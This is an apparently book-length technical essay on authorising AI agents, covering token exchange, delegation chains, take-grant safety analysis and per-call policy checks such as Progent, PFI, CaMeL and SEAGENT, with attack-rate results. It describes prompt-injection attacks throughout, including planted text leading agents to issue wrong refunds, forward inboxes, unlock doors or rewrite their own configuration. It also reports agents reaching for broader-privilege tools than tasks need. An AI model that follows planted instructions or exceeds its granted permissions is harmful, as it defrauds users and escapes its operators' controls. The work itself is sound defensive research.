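The harness sends the authorisation server the clerk's token, the agent's own token, and the requested audience and scope. The server verifies both tokens. The clerk's token may include a "may_act" field that names who is allowed to act for her. If the server accepts the request, it signs a new token with the clerk as subject and the agent as actor. The harness uses the new token with the refund service and doesn't send the clerk's original token beyond the authorisation server.

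The standard supports both delegation, in which the agent keeps a separate identity while acting for the clerk, and impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the agent from the clerk. According to *OAuth Token Exchange*, by the login-software company Descope, a request with only the clerk's token produces impersonation, and delegation also requires the agent's token. A developer who leaves out the agent's token may therefore get a working system that produces the same misleading log as if the agent had used the clerk's password.

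Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower than the old one. Silverlock points out that the server's policy determines what it issues, so the retailer has to write a policy that only ever narrows a token's authority.

### The intersection rule

That policy can be one line. The agent's effective authority for a task is whatever the user's rights (U), the agent's ceiling (A) and the task's grant (T) all allow:

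effective authority = U ∩ A ∩ T.

In Silverlock's design, the person or system responsible for a type of task writes a template for it in advance. When a task begins, the access system grants only the rights that the template allows and that both the agent and whoever started the task already hold. It then applies any restrictions set by the data's owner. The agent cannot negotiate for more rights while it works. If it needs more, somebody has to authorise a new task.

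For the kettle, the three sets are as follows:

- U: the junior clerk may read her own shop's orders and refund up to £20 on each.
- A: the refund agent may read any order and issue refunds of any size, though an employee must approve those above £50.
- T: this task covers reading order 4471, which is from her shop, and refunding up to its price of £35.

The intersection allows the agent to read order 4471 and refund up to £20 on it. If the model follows a planted instruction to refund £500, or to refund somebody else's order, the refund service rejects the request. The customer is owed £35, which is more than the clerk may refund, so the clerk has to pass the case to a supervisor. If the supervisor may refund up to £100 and starts a new task, the intersection rises to £35, the limit set by the task's grant.

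The rule fails if the agent logs in as "refunds-service". The refund service then doesn't receive the clerk's name, so it cannot include U in the calculation and relies on the account's own rights. The clerk can have the agent refund £50 on any shop's orders without approval, although nobody has changed her rights, the agent's settings or the £50 limit. The retailer can't fix this by lowering the account's limit to £20, because the call-centre software needs to make larger refunds. The harness could apply the clerk's limit before using the account, but the refund service couldn't verify that it had, and a bug in the harness could let the agent use all of the account's rights.

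The rule is harder to apply when an agent exists to do what its users cannot. A customer who complains through the retailer's website has no right to issue refunds, so if U is the customer's rights, the intersection contains no refund. The retailer can instead have the agent act for the head of customer service, who may authorise refunds, and record her standing permission for this type of task. The customer's identity then belongs in T, where it restricts the agent to that customer's own orders. This works, but U now restricts very little, and almost all the protection depends on how carefully somebody wrote the template.

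### Passing rights to sub-agents

An agent that divides its job among other agents is an orchestrator, and the agents it creates or calls are its sub-agents. If the refund agent asks a sub-agent to find out whether the courier recorded any damage, the sub-agent needs to read order 4471 but does not need to issue refunds.

Three conditions keep such a chain from widening authority. The child's scope must lie within its parent's, its token must expire no later than the parent's, and a record must show who delegated what to whom. If S₀ is the scope of the original token, S₁ that of the first sub-agent and so on, then the scopes satisfy

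S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ.

The last sub-agent in a delegation chain cannot have a right that the original token lacked, however long the chain is. Checking this has to include comparing amounts and order numbers as well as the names of actions. For example, "refund up to £50" exceeds "refund up to £20", although both are refunds.

A single delegation that grants more than the parent holds can break this guarantee, even if every later one follows the rule. Suppose the courier sub-agent, which may only read the order, calls a third agent that helps with claims. The authorisation server gives the third agent the default rights for its role, including refunds up to £50. That agent creates a fourth and correctly gives it a lower refund limit of £40. The fourth agent's token passes the check because it is within its parent's, yet it allows twice what the clerk may refund.

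The last service in a delegation chain may be unable to detect that authority has widened along the way. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control company Permit.io, describes agent A calling agent B, which then calls service C. Service C often receives only B's credential, without the original user's limits. A safer service would allow only the rights common to every scope in the chain (S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ), so a right added by one link would have no effect. To do this, it needs a trustworthy copy of every scope.

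RFC 8693 does not ensure that rights shrink as they are delegated. Its tokens can carry a nested list of earlier actors, but that list is for information only, and services are told not to base access decisions on it. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the context of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents so that rights shrink along the way. Until such a standard is in general use, the retailer's authorisation server has to refuse any child token that grants more than its parent, and its services have to refuse agents that arrive with standing rights of their own.

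When a task runs late, the Cloud Security Alliance would let an agent extend its token's expiry but never expand its permissions. Silverlock also sets a maximum lifetime for the whole task, which no renewal can exceed. Without that limit, a compromised agent could keep renewing a narrow token indefinitely. If the clerk cancels the task early, sub-agents may still hold valid tokens, so the retailer also needs a way to revoke them.

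Silverlock would record the delegation chain by logging the task, the person who started it, the current actor, the scope requested and the result of each decision. An investigator could then see what one agent did and what all agents did on one clerk's behalf. The harness and the services have to write these entries, because planted text that changes a model's actions can also change its account of them.

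### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is working on how organisations can combine these controls. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to build example systems from commercial products. The project would use existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and begin with agents inside organisations, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources.

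In their concept paper, which consists mostly of questions, Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to unpredictable tasks and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. They also point out that an agent may combine data from several sources into an answer that its user isn't authorised to see, which checking files one at a time would miss.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, which reports on a talk by Galluzzo, says respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or adaptations of existing ones, and more of them favoured adaptation. NIST has also decided to cover agents that consumers use. These are more difficult because a shop has little control over a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the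 agent from the customer if the customer has given it a password.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be accountable under its own identity and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to publish a practice guide with example implementations, but the listing for a November talk by Galluzzo still describes the demonstration project as planned. A retailer building a refund agent now can use finished standards for tokens and token exchange, but has to design much of the intersection and chain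 checking itself.

### Whether a right can ever reach a given agent

Checking each token as it is issued does not show whether a sequence of permitted steps, perhaps involving agents created later, could eventually give the refund agent a right it must never have.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question for access control in general. They represented a system's permissions as a table with a row for each principal, a column for each object and a list of rights in each cell. A set of commands can change the table, including by adding new principals and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another principal the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

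Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that the safety question, whether a given right can leak, is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every possible system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They showed how to store the tape in the permissions table and write commands that imitate the machine's steps, creating new principals whenever the machine uses more tape. The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question correctly would therefore also determine whether any Turing machine halts, which Turing had proved impossible.

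The result doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe. If no command can create principals or objects, for instance, the table has a finite number of possible states, and a computer could in principle search them all. But ten agents, twenty files and three kinds of right give 600 yes-or-no entries and up to 2⁶⁰⁰ states, so the search may be hopeless in practice.

A more useful approach is to restrict how rights can move. The take-grant model draws principals and objects as points in a graph, with arrows for the rights that one has over another. It has four rules:

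- **Take:** if X has a take right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has.
- **Grant:** if X has a grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- **Create:** X can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up rights that it has.

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, showed that in a graph of active principals, X can acquire a right if X already has it, or if a path of take and grant arrows connects X to somebody who does. The arrows can point either way. A computer can therefore answer the safety question by searching for such a path, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the rules allow any number of new points.

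Suppose the refund agent has a take right over an orchestrator, which can write to the file that contains the agent's policy:

refund agent —take→ orchestrator —write→ policy file

The agent applies the take rule once and acquires the orchestrator's write right. It can now edit the policy that governs it. In a real system, the take arrow might stand for permission to read the folder where the orchestrator keeps its token. The retailer removes the arrow by moving the token to a store that only the orchestrator's account can read. No take or grant arrow then connects the two agents, so no sequence of the four rules can give the refund agent the write right. (The policy file is passive and has no rights of its own, so it doesn't create another route.)

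A take arrow in the opposite direction, from the orchestrator to the refund agent, would undo this repair, though it looks harmless because the orchestrator is supposed to be in charge. The refund agent could create a new point, with take and grant rights over it. The orchestrator could take the grant right from the agent and use it to give the new point write access to the policy. The agent could then take that access from the new point. This route requires the orchestrator's cooperation, which is possible under the model's worst-case assumption that every principal may cooperate. That assumption is sensible for an orchestrator built on a language model, because planted text could mislead it.

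The proof covers only the arrows in the graph. A password left in a log file is a take arrow missing from the graph, and NIST warns that agents may find and use such orphaned credentials. Real permission systems also have conditions that the model lacks, such as time limits and approvals. An analyst can handle many of these by drawing the arrow as if the condition were always met. This may produce false alarms, but a finding that no path exists remains valid as long as the graph includes every way rights can move.

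The check is fast, so the retailer can repeat it before every change to permissions and reject any change that would connect the agent to its own policy. Next Generation Access Control, one of the standards Booth and colleagues are considering, already represents access policies as a graph, although its rules differ from take-grant's.

The refund agent might also change its policy without acquiring any right, by persuading the orchestrator to edit the file. The orchestrator would then be a confused deputy, and the proof would still be correct because the agent never gained the right to write to the file. The retailer can prevent this by moving that right from the orchestrator to an administrator whose account no agent can use.

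## Checking each action against a policy

A narrow token limits which orders the refund agent can reach and how much it can refund, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending a permitted refund to a card number it found in a stranger's email. To prevent that, the retailer needs a policy check that runs outside the model and decides before each action whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person. Adaptive attackers have defeated many filters that work inside or around the model, which is one reason to enforce the rules outside it.

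### The check as an algorithm

The check has four inputs: the tool, its arguments (the values the model supplies, such as an amount), the principal, and the origin of the data that led to the call. Suppose customers log in to the retailer's website to complain, and the refund agent deals with each complaint as a separate task. Its rules could be:

```
check(tool, args, principal, origin):

    if tool is read_order or issue_refund:
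        if buyer(args.order) is not principal.customer:   REFUSE

    if tool is read_order:                                ALLOW

    if tool is issue_refund:
        total = refunded_so_far(args.order) + args.amount
        if args.amount <= 0:                              REFUSE
        if total > price(args.order):                     REFUSE
        if total > 50:                                    ASK
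        if origin(args.card) is not the order record:     ASK
        ALLOW

    REFUSE
```

The check ends at the first rule that gives an answer. The harness looks up the buyer, the price and the earlier refunds in the retailer's database, so nothing in the conversation can change them. The running total also prevents a £200 refund from being split into four of £50.

A customer complains that the kettle she bought for £35 (order 4471) arrived broken. The table shows three calls that the model might request while handling her complaint.

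| Call | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £35 on order 4471 to the card in the order record | She bought the kettle, and the total and the card are within the rules | Allow |
| Refund £35 on order 4471 to a card number from her message | The order and total are fine, but the card number came from the message | Ask |
| Refund £40 on order 5120 to a card number from her message | Another customer bought this order | Refuse |

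People do replace lost cards, so the second call may be legitimate, and an employee decides. If the rule allowing refunds up to £50 came before the rule about cards, the harness would pay the refund without an employee's approval. The third call is the fraud with a stranger's order number described earlier. The check stops it without determining whether the customer is lying or somebody has planted text in her message. The last line refuses every call that the earlier rules don't cover, such as one that exports the whole customer database.

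The check has to run at every call because the right answer can change during a task. If the model requests the first refund again a minute later, the tool and arguments are identical, but the check refuses because a second refund would bring the total to £70 on a £35 kettle. If the system had only decided at start-up that the agent may refund order 4471, both refunds would have gone through. A manager may also lower the limit while the agent is working, or the agent may read a message containing planted text. If two identical calls arrive at the same moment, the total could still be zero when each is checked, and both would be allowed, so the refund service has to check the total and record the refund in one step.

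### Rules about tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that developers can insert between an existing agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, subject to conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of recipients or a text pattern. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent or ask the user, but by default it returns an error message with the reason, so that the agent can continue with the task.

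Progent updates its rules as the task proceeds and has no separate input for the origin of data. In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list requires the agent to read the 20 latest emails and post a summary on the messaging service Slack, so Progent adds rules for those tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent limits posting to that name. One of the 20 emails contains planted text that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

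Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the results of tool calls. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an unprotected agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1.0% of the time with Progent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved harmful tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand reduced the rate to zero.

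Progent was also tested on a system with a coordinator and six specialised agents for jobs such as banking and web browsing. It treated the whole system as one agent, applied a single policy to that system's interactions with the outside world, and stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without Progent.

A check on tools and arguments can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls. If planted text persuades an agent to book one suitable hotel instead of another, the resulting call is an ordinary booking that the policy permits. Shi and colleagues consider such attacks outside Progent's scope and removed two of them from AgentDojo.

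### Recording where data came from

The rule about card numbers needs a reliable record of where each value came from. As with the delegation log, that record has to come from outside the model. Kim and colleagues' proposed system, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), keeps the record by splitting the agent in two. A trusted agent receives the user's request and can call every tool. An untrusted agent reads outside text and has few permissions, or none by default.

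If the retailer used PFI, a customer's message would reach the trusted agent only as a label, such as #DATA0. To find out what broke, the trusted agent would send the untrusted agent the label and a format for the answer. The untrusted agent would read the message and reply, and its reply would also reach the trusted agent as a label. The trusted agent can use a label in a tool call, and PFI substitutes the real value when the call runs. Instructions planted in the message therefore stay out of the trusted agent's context, so it can't follow them.

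The message can still supply a harmful value, such as a thief's card number. PFI alerts the user whenever untrusted data is about to enter an operation that the untrusted agent is not allowed to perform. It also alerts the user before the trusted agent follows instructions from outside text, such as an installation guide. The alert shows the data, its source and its intended use.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on modified versions of AgentDojo and of AgentBench OS, a benchmark of file and system tasks. They added attacks without hidden instructions, such as phishing links and false information. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 81% of the AgentDojo tasks without PFI and in none with it. But the researchers counted an attack as a failure whenever PFI alerted the user, so the result with PFI assumes that the user responds correctly to every alert.

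PFI also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed from 81% to 62%. Kim and colleagues examined 108 failures in tasks that the unprotected agent had completed. They attributed 76% of these failures to the trusted agent using labels incorrectly or asking the untrusted agent poor questions. The AgentDojo tasks also took 63% longer with PFI and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

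PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, even if the data is harmless. If the retailer took order numbers from customers' messages and trusted none of them, an employee would receive an alert for every refund. PFI lets tool developers and users mark sources as trusted, which reduces alerts but removes protection if an attacker can write to one of those sources.

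CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any outside text can influence it. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. For the kettle, the program might read the order, have a second model extract the fault from the complaint, and refund the price to the card on record. The second model, which is quarantined, only processes text and can't call tools. An interpreter then runs the program and attaches labels to each value that record its source and who may receive it. A rule can refuse a call because of those labels. (CaMeL's designers call them capabilities, but they differ from the tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described.)

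In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an attack that left CaMeL's program unchanged. The owner of a smart home asked an agent to give front-door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but planted text in the message substituted the attacker's ID, so the attacker got access. A rule could have required the owner to confirm any ID that came from a message, but the owner would still have had to notice that the ID was wrong.

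Christodorescu and colleagues point out that fixing the plan in advance also makes an agent less flexible, because it can't freely change its plan in response to what it reads. This matters little for the refund agent, since most complaints require the same few steps. It would matter more for the agent with the to-do list, which has to read the email before it can plan the rest of the task.

### Following information from one agent to another

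When several agents work together, a trustworthy agent may call a tool at the request of an untrustworthy one. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a search agent from an outside developer and a trusted agent that controlled the door locks. The search agent had hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to open the front door before each search. The lock agent complied, which made it a confused deputy. A check of only the agent making the call would have allowed it.

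Their system, SEAGENT, applies mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules applies to every agent and none of the agents can change it. During each task SEAGENT builds a graph with points for users, agents, tool calls and document databases, and adds an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Before a tool runs, SEAGENT compares the paths in the graph with its rules. The path in the example is:

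search agent → lock agent → UnlockDoor

Somebody has already labelled the search agent unverified and UnlockDoor highly sensitive. One rule denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them, so SEAGENT blocks the call.

Other labels record whether a tool reads, writes or executes something, whether its results are private, and whether those results come from a trusted source. The rules can refer to labels instead of particular tools, so an administrator who adds a tool often only has to label it. But general rules can block legitimate work. One of SEAGENT's rules denies any path from unverified outside information to a tool that can make a change of moderate or high sensitivity. If the retailer labelled customers' messages and the refund tool accordingly, this rule would block every refund that followed a complaint. The retailer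 would have to change "deny" to "ask", or add conditions on the order and the amount, which SEAGENT supports.

SEAGENT allows calls that match no rule, whereas Progent blocks them. SEAGENT's default causes fewer interruptions but also allows harmful calls that the rule writers didn't anticipate. When a rule requires SEAGENT to ask the user, the user can choose to always allow the same pattern, and SEAGENT then adds a permanent rule that takes priority over the others. As with "don't ask again" in Claude Code, one hasty answer can increase the agent's autonomy in later tasks.

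On AgentDojo, SEAGENT reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.1% to zero. Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure the effect on legitimate work. On single-request tasks, the protected agent was about as accurate as the unprotected one, and SEAGENT wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to save a health record or book an appointment. In longer conversations, which required SEAGENT's memory component, the protected agent averaged 68% accuracy, compared with 73% for the unprotected one.

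The evidence that SEAGENT protects multi-agent systems is weaker. The door lock example is a case study, not a large-scale test. Ji and colleagues also ran legitimate multi-agent tasks, on which SEAGENT performed as well as an unprotected system or better. But they didn't enforce the rules in those runs, so the results don't show how many legitimate requests between agents the rules would block.

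### Which results can be compared

| System and benchmark | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Legitimate tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same | 6% of policy updates need approval |
| PFI, modified AgentDojo | 81.4% | 0% | 81.4% without, 61.9% with | 63% more time, 91% more model tokens |
| PFI, modified AgentBench OS | 100% | 0% | 89.5% without, 68.4% with | 215% more time, 254% more model tokens |
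| SEAGENT, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% | 73.0% without, 68.3% with (on API-Bank) | Under 0.01 seconds for the check, 1 to 4 seconds per API-Bank task with the memory component |

The most reliable comparisons are within each row, because each team ran its agent with and without protection. Progent's and SEAGENT's AgentDojo results are also roughly comparable, since attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded at almost the same rate. The difference between 1.0% and zero is still weak evidence of which design is better, because Shi and colleagues removed two attacks and let Progent add any permission its policy model proposed. PFI's results come from a different test, for which Kim and colleagues changed some of the tasks, added new attacks, and counted the share of tasks in which any attack succeeded.

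A check that refused every call would have an attack success rate of zero, so a zero rate is informative only alongside the share of legitimate tasks completed on the same benchmark. The results for Progent and PFI include both figures from the same benchmark, while those for SEAGENT combine two benchmarks.

The age of the models also affects these results. Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and follows planted instructions fairly often. With Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. A company whose model already resists most attacks can therefore expect a smaller reduction in successful attacks than these benchmarks suggest, although a fixed rule remains useful for the attacks that the model misses.

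### Agents that choose broader tools than they need

An agent can use broader permissions than it needs even when nobody is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 (one of the eleven models tested), followed by human reviewers, confirmed that each tool could complete the task alone. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

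The study measured how often a model used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after one narrow tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. The measure is strict, since a human engineer might also try something else after two failures, but the third narrow tool would have worked with less risk.

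Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't carry over to tool choice. It reduced one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing models to prefer narrow tools and retry them before escalating helped, but the effect weakened after errors. The most effective remedy was additional training on examples of careful tool choice, followed by training that rewarded the model for staying with narrow tools. This reduced Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessarily broad tools to 27.0%, with little effect on its general abilities.

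Even after that training, the model chose an unnecessarily broad tool in more than a quarter of tasks, so the check has to block tools that the task doesn't need. If a connection error stops the refund agent from reading order 4471, it might try to export the customer database instead, which the last line of its rules would block. Being blocked might also lead the agent to try another tool, although Yang and colleagues tested only temporary errors. The retailer therefore needs to consider every tool that can reach the same data.

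### Who writes the policy

The retailer can write the refund agent's rules by hand because the agent's tasks are similar. A general assistant may receive a different task every hour, and its user may know little about security. Progent therefore combines fixed rules for every task, written by an organisation, a developer or a user, with rules that a language model writes for the particular task. The model's rules can't allow anything that the fixed rules forbid.

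The model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest. This is reasonable when an employee gives an assistant a task, but not when a customer wants a refund. If a customer asked for £500, the model might write a rule that allowed it. The retailer should let customers' requests determine the rules only within limits it has set itself.

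Updates during the task are riskier because they depend on text that an attacker may have written. Progent reduces this risk by generating each update in two steps. The model first decides whether the latest tool call could require an update, without access to the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. Planted text can still influence that proposal, so Progent compares the new policy with the old one.

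Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. Any other update is a widening, even if it removes more permissions than it adds. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, it searches for arguments that P′ allows and P doesn't.

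Suppose the current rule allows refunds up to £35 on order 4471. If the model proposes lowering the limit to £20 on that order, the solver finds no newly allowed calls and Progent applies the change automatically. If the model instead proposes allowing refunds up to £20 on any order, the solver finds a newly allowed call, such as a £10 refund on order 5120, and Progent requires approval, although the limit is lower. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow, even if planted text has misled the model.

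Narrowing a policy can still do harm. In the to-do list example, Progent first allowed the agent to post to any Slack name and later limited it to the user's. If an attacker had controlled the result of the lookup, the model could have limited posting to the attacker's name instead. The solver would have accepted this change because the earlier rule already allowed posts to anyone, and approving that rule would have been the real mistake.

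Progent can also run with a policy that can only be narrowed. It then automatically refuses every change that would widen the policy, so nobody has to review requests, but the agent can't complete a task if its first policy left out a necessary tool. For example, the agent with the to-do list would find the email and then have to stop.

Shi and colleagues compared several settings on AgentDojo. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When Progent accepted every update, including those that widened the policy, the rate was 1.0% and the agent completed more tasks. Refusing every update that widened the policy lowered the rate slightly further. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every update that widened it.

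The 1.0% result measures how well the model wrote rules despite the planted text. It does not test the solver's guarantee, because Progent accepted updates that widened the policy whatever the solver found. Shi and colleagues also attacked the updates directly, including with text that told the model to allow all tools, but these attacks raised the success rate only slightly.

The result for human review assumes a careful reviewer who would never, for instance, allow payments to arbitrary recipients. The testers in Anthropic's study were much less careful. However, Progent rarely needs human approval, since only 6% of updates widened the policy.

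A policy that can only become narrower suits the refund agent, because the retailer knows in advance which tools a complaint requires and an employee can handle the exceptions as separate tasks. A general assistant probably needs to be able to request more permissions. Its user should approve access to a particular recipient or file instead of a whole tool, and the permission should expire when the task ends.

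### Agents that work through screens

The systems described so far depend on tools with clear names and arguments. Many agents instead use a browser or desktop as a person does, by clicking and typing. If the retailer's refund system has only a web page, the agent's action may be "click at position 640, 410", which could confirm a £20 refund, confirm a £2,000 refund or delete the order. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write rules for such actions. This is the main objection to policy checks as a general solution, because when an agent has its widest access through an ordinary screen, the check may have little information about what each action will do.

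One response is to apply the rules to the HTTP requests and responses that pass between a browser and a website, as Christodorescu and colleagues do with ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents. However the agent clicks, the browser has to send the website a request to issue the refund, and that request would normally contain the order and the amount. The retailer could then apply much the same rules as before. Each website's developers have to explain what its requests mean, and researchers still have to find a reliable way to derive such rules from what a user asks the agent to do. The method also doesn't cover desktop programs that change local files without contacting a website.

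Progent doesn't yet handle agents that work through screens. Shi and colleagues suggest that a future version could restrict clicks to one application or one region of the screen. That would keep the agent out of unrelated programs, but it would be weak within a web page, because a different button may appear in the same place after the page changes.

The retailer can avoid much of the problem in its own systems by also enforcing the limits in the refund service. The service then rejects a £2,000 refund whether the request came from a tool or from a click. This doesn't help when the agent uses a supplier's website, because the retailer doesn't control the service behind it. In that case, the retailer can give the agent an account with few rights, or replace the browser with a tool that performs only the operation the agent needs.

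## Restricting the interfaces through which commands arrive

A refund service that enforces its own limits can still pay out too much if an unauthorised person can reach the function that sets them. An agent usually receives commands through several interfaces, some of which its owner may have forgotten, and the retailer has to decide which commands each one may accept.

### Data, tasks and settings

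Data is material for the agent to work on, such as a photograph of a broken kettle. A task instruction starts or directs work within the agent's existing authority. A change to settings alters R, the set of actions the agent can take, or H, the set that needs approval. The retailer could divide its refund agent's interfaces like this:

| Interface | What it should carry | How the harness enforces this |
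|---|---|---|
| Chat with customers | Data, and requests for a refund | It takes the customer's identity from the login and runs the policy check on every call |
| Files and web pages | Data | It records their origin, so that rules can treat values from them as untrusted |
| Tool responses | Data | It accepts only the expected format and records the origin |
| Messages from other agents | Data, and tasks from named agents | It verifies the sender and accepts only tasks within the sender's rights |
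| Programming interface, for the retailer's other software | Tasks | It requires a separate token from each program and offers no function that changes settings |
| Local port | Tasks from one known program | It requires a token and checks where each request came from |
| Debugging functions | Settings and internal data, on test systems only | The live version leaves them out |

Changes to settings then have only one way in, an administrator's page with its own login, which the agent cannot open.

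The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving the prompt a clear hierarchy of instructions, so that the developer's rules take priority over text the agent retrieves. This should stop some prompt injections, but the harness can enforce this priority more reliably because it controls which functions each interface can reach.

### The rule for untrusted channels

The central design rule is that no channel carrying untrusted content may reach a function that changes R or H. Indirect routes count too. Once a customer's message is in the model's context, it can influence any tool call the model requests, so it can reach every tool the agent has:

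customer's message → model → tool → refund limit

The retailer gives the agent no tool that can change the policy, and the agent's account can read the refund limit but not edit it. A customer who writes that her £35 kettle arrived broken can start a refund, because her message leads to a tool call that the policy check allows. If she writes that she is a manager and wants the limit raised to £500, the model may treat this as true, but it has no tool that can raise the limit.

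A request to increase the system's autonomy has to fail if it arrives through the wrong interface, even when it is genuine. If the head of customer service types a new limit into the customer chat, the limit does not change, and she has to use the administrator's page instead. If the system accepted her instruction through the chat, it would also have to detect everyone who pretended to be her.

This is stricter than the earlier rule for settings files, which let an agent keep an action that shrinks H if a person had to approve it. A coding agent that edits project files all day may need that freedom, but a retailer rarely changes its refund limit, so it loses little by removing the action.

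The route by which someone raises an AI system's autonomy limit doesn't have to include a model. For example, if a nightly program raised the limit whenever complaints accumulated, customers could raise it by complaining.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, had a gap of this kind until April 2026. Its agent had a tool for changing the configuration of the gateway, the program that runs the assistant and holds its settings. A hand-written list named the settings that the agent must not change. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the configuration grew to include sensitive settings that the list didn't cover. As a result, planted text could lead the model to make lasting changes to how OpenClaw ran commands, forwarded credentials and applied its operator's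 policies. Only the assistant's owner had access to the tool, but the model could still follow a stranger's text during the owner's session.

Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of settings the agent may not change with a short list of those it may. It rejects all other changes, so any setting a developer adds later is protected from the start. The agent may still change some prompt and model settings. These changes don't widen what the harness allows, although planted text in a stored prompt could mislead the model in later sessions.

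### Why a local port is not private

Many agents run on the user's own computer and accept commands through a port, a numbered address where a program waits for connections. The developer can restrict the port to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. It is tempting to conclude that the port needs no password. But the user's browser is also a program on that computer, and it runs code from every website the user visits. (The data bus in a car raises a similar problem, because any device connected to it can send messages.)

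Browsers restrict what a page can do to other sites, but the restrictions have gaps. A page can often send a request to another address even when the browser blocks it from reading the reply, and the request alone may start an action. Browsers may also let a page open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to another site and rely on the receiving program to refuse the connection.

A technique called DNS rebinding also lets the attacker's page read the local program's replies. After the page has loaded, the attacker changes the address behind his domain name so that the name leads to the user's computer. The browser then treats the local program as part of the attacker's site.

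Developers can combine several repairs:

| Repair | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Require a secret token with every request | Pages and programs without the token | Anyone who obtains the token |
| Check the Origin header, where the browser names the site that sent the request | Pages from unfamiliar sites | Other programs, which can write any origin |
| Check the Host header, where the browser names the site it is trying to reach | DNS rebinding, because the header still contains the attacker's domain name | Other programs, which can write any host |
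| Tie the token to one session | Use of a stolen token elsewhere or after the session has ended | Misuse within the session |
| Replace the port with a private channel | Web pages, which cannot connect to it | Malicious software running under the user's account |

The header checks work against web pages because the browser writes these headers and the page's code cannot change them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting agents to tools, makes only one of these repairs compulsory. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check the Origin header and refuse a request if the header is present and invalid. It only recommends authentication and restricting local servers to the loopback address. A server can therefore meet this requirement and still take commands from any program on the computer.

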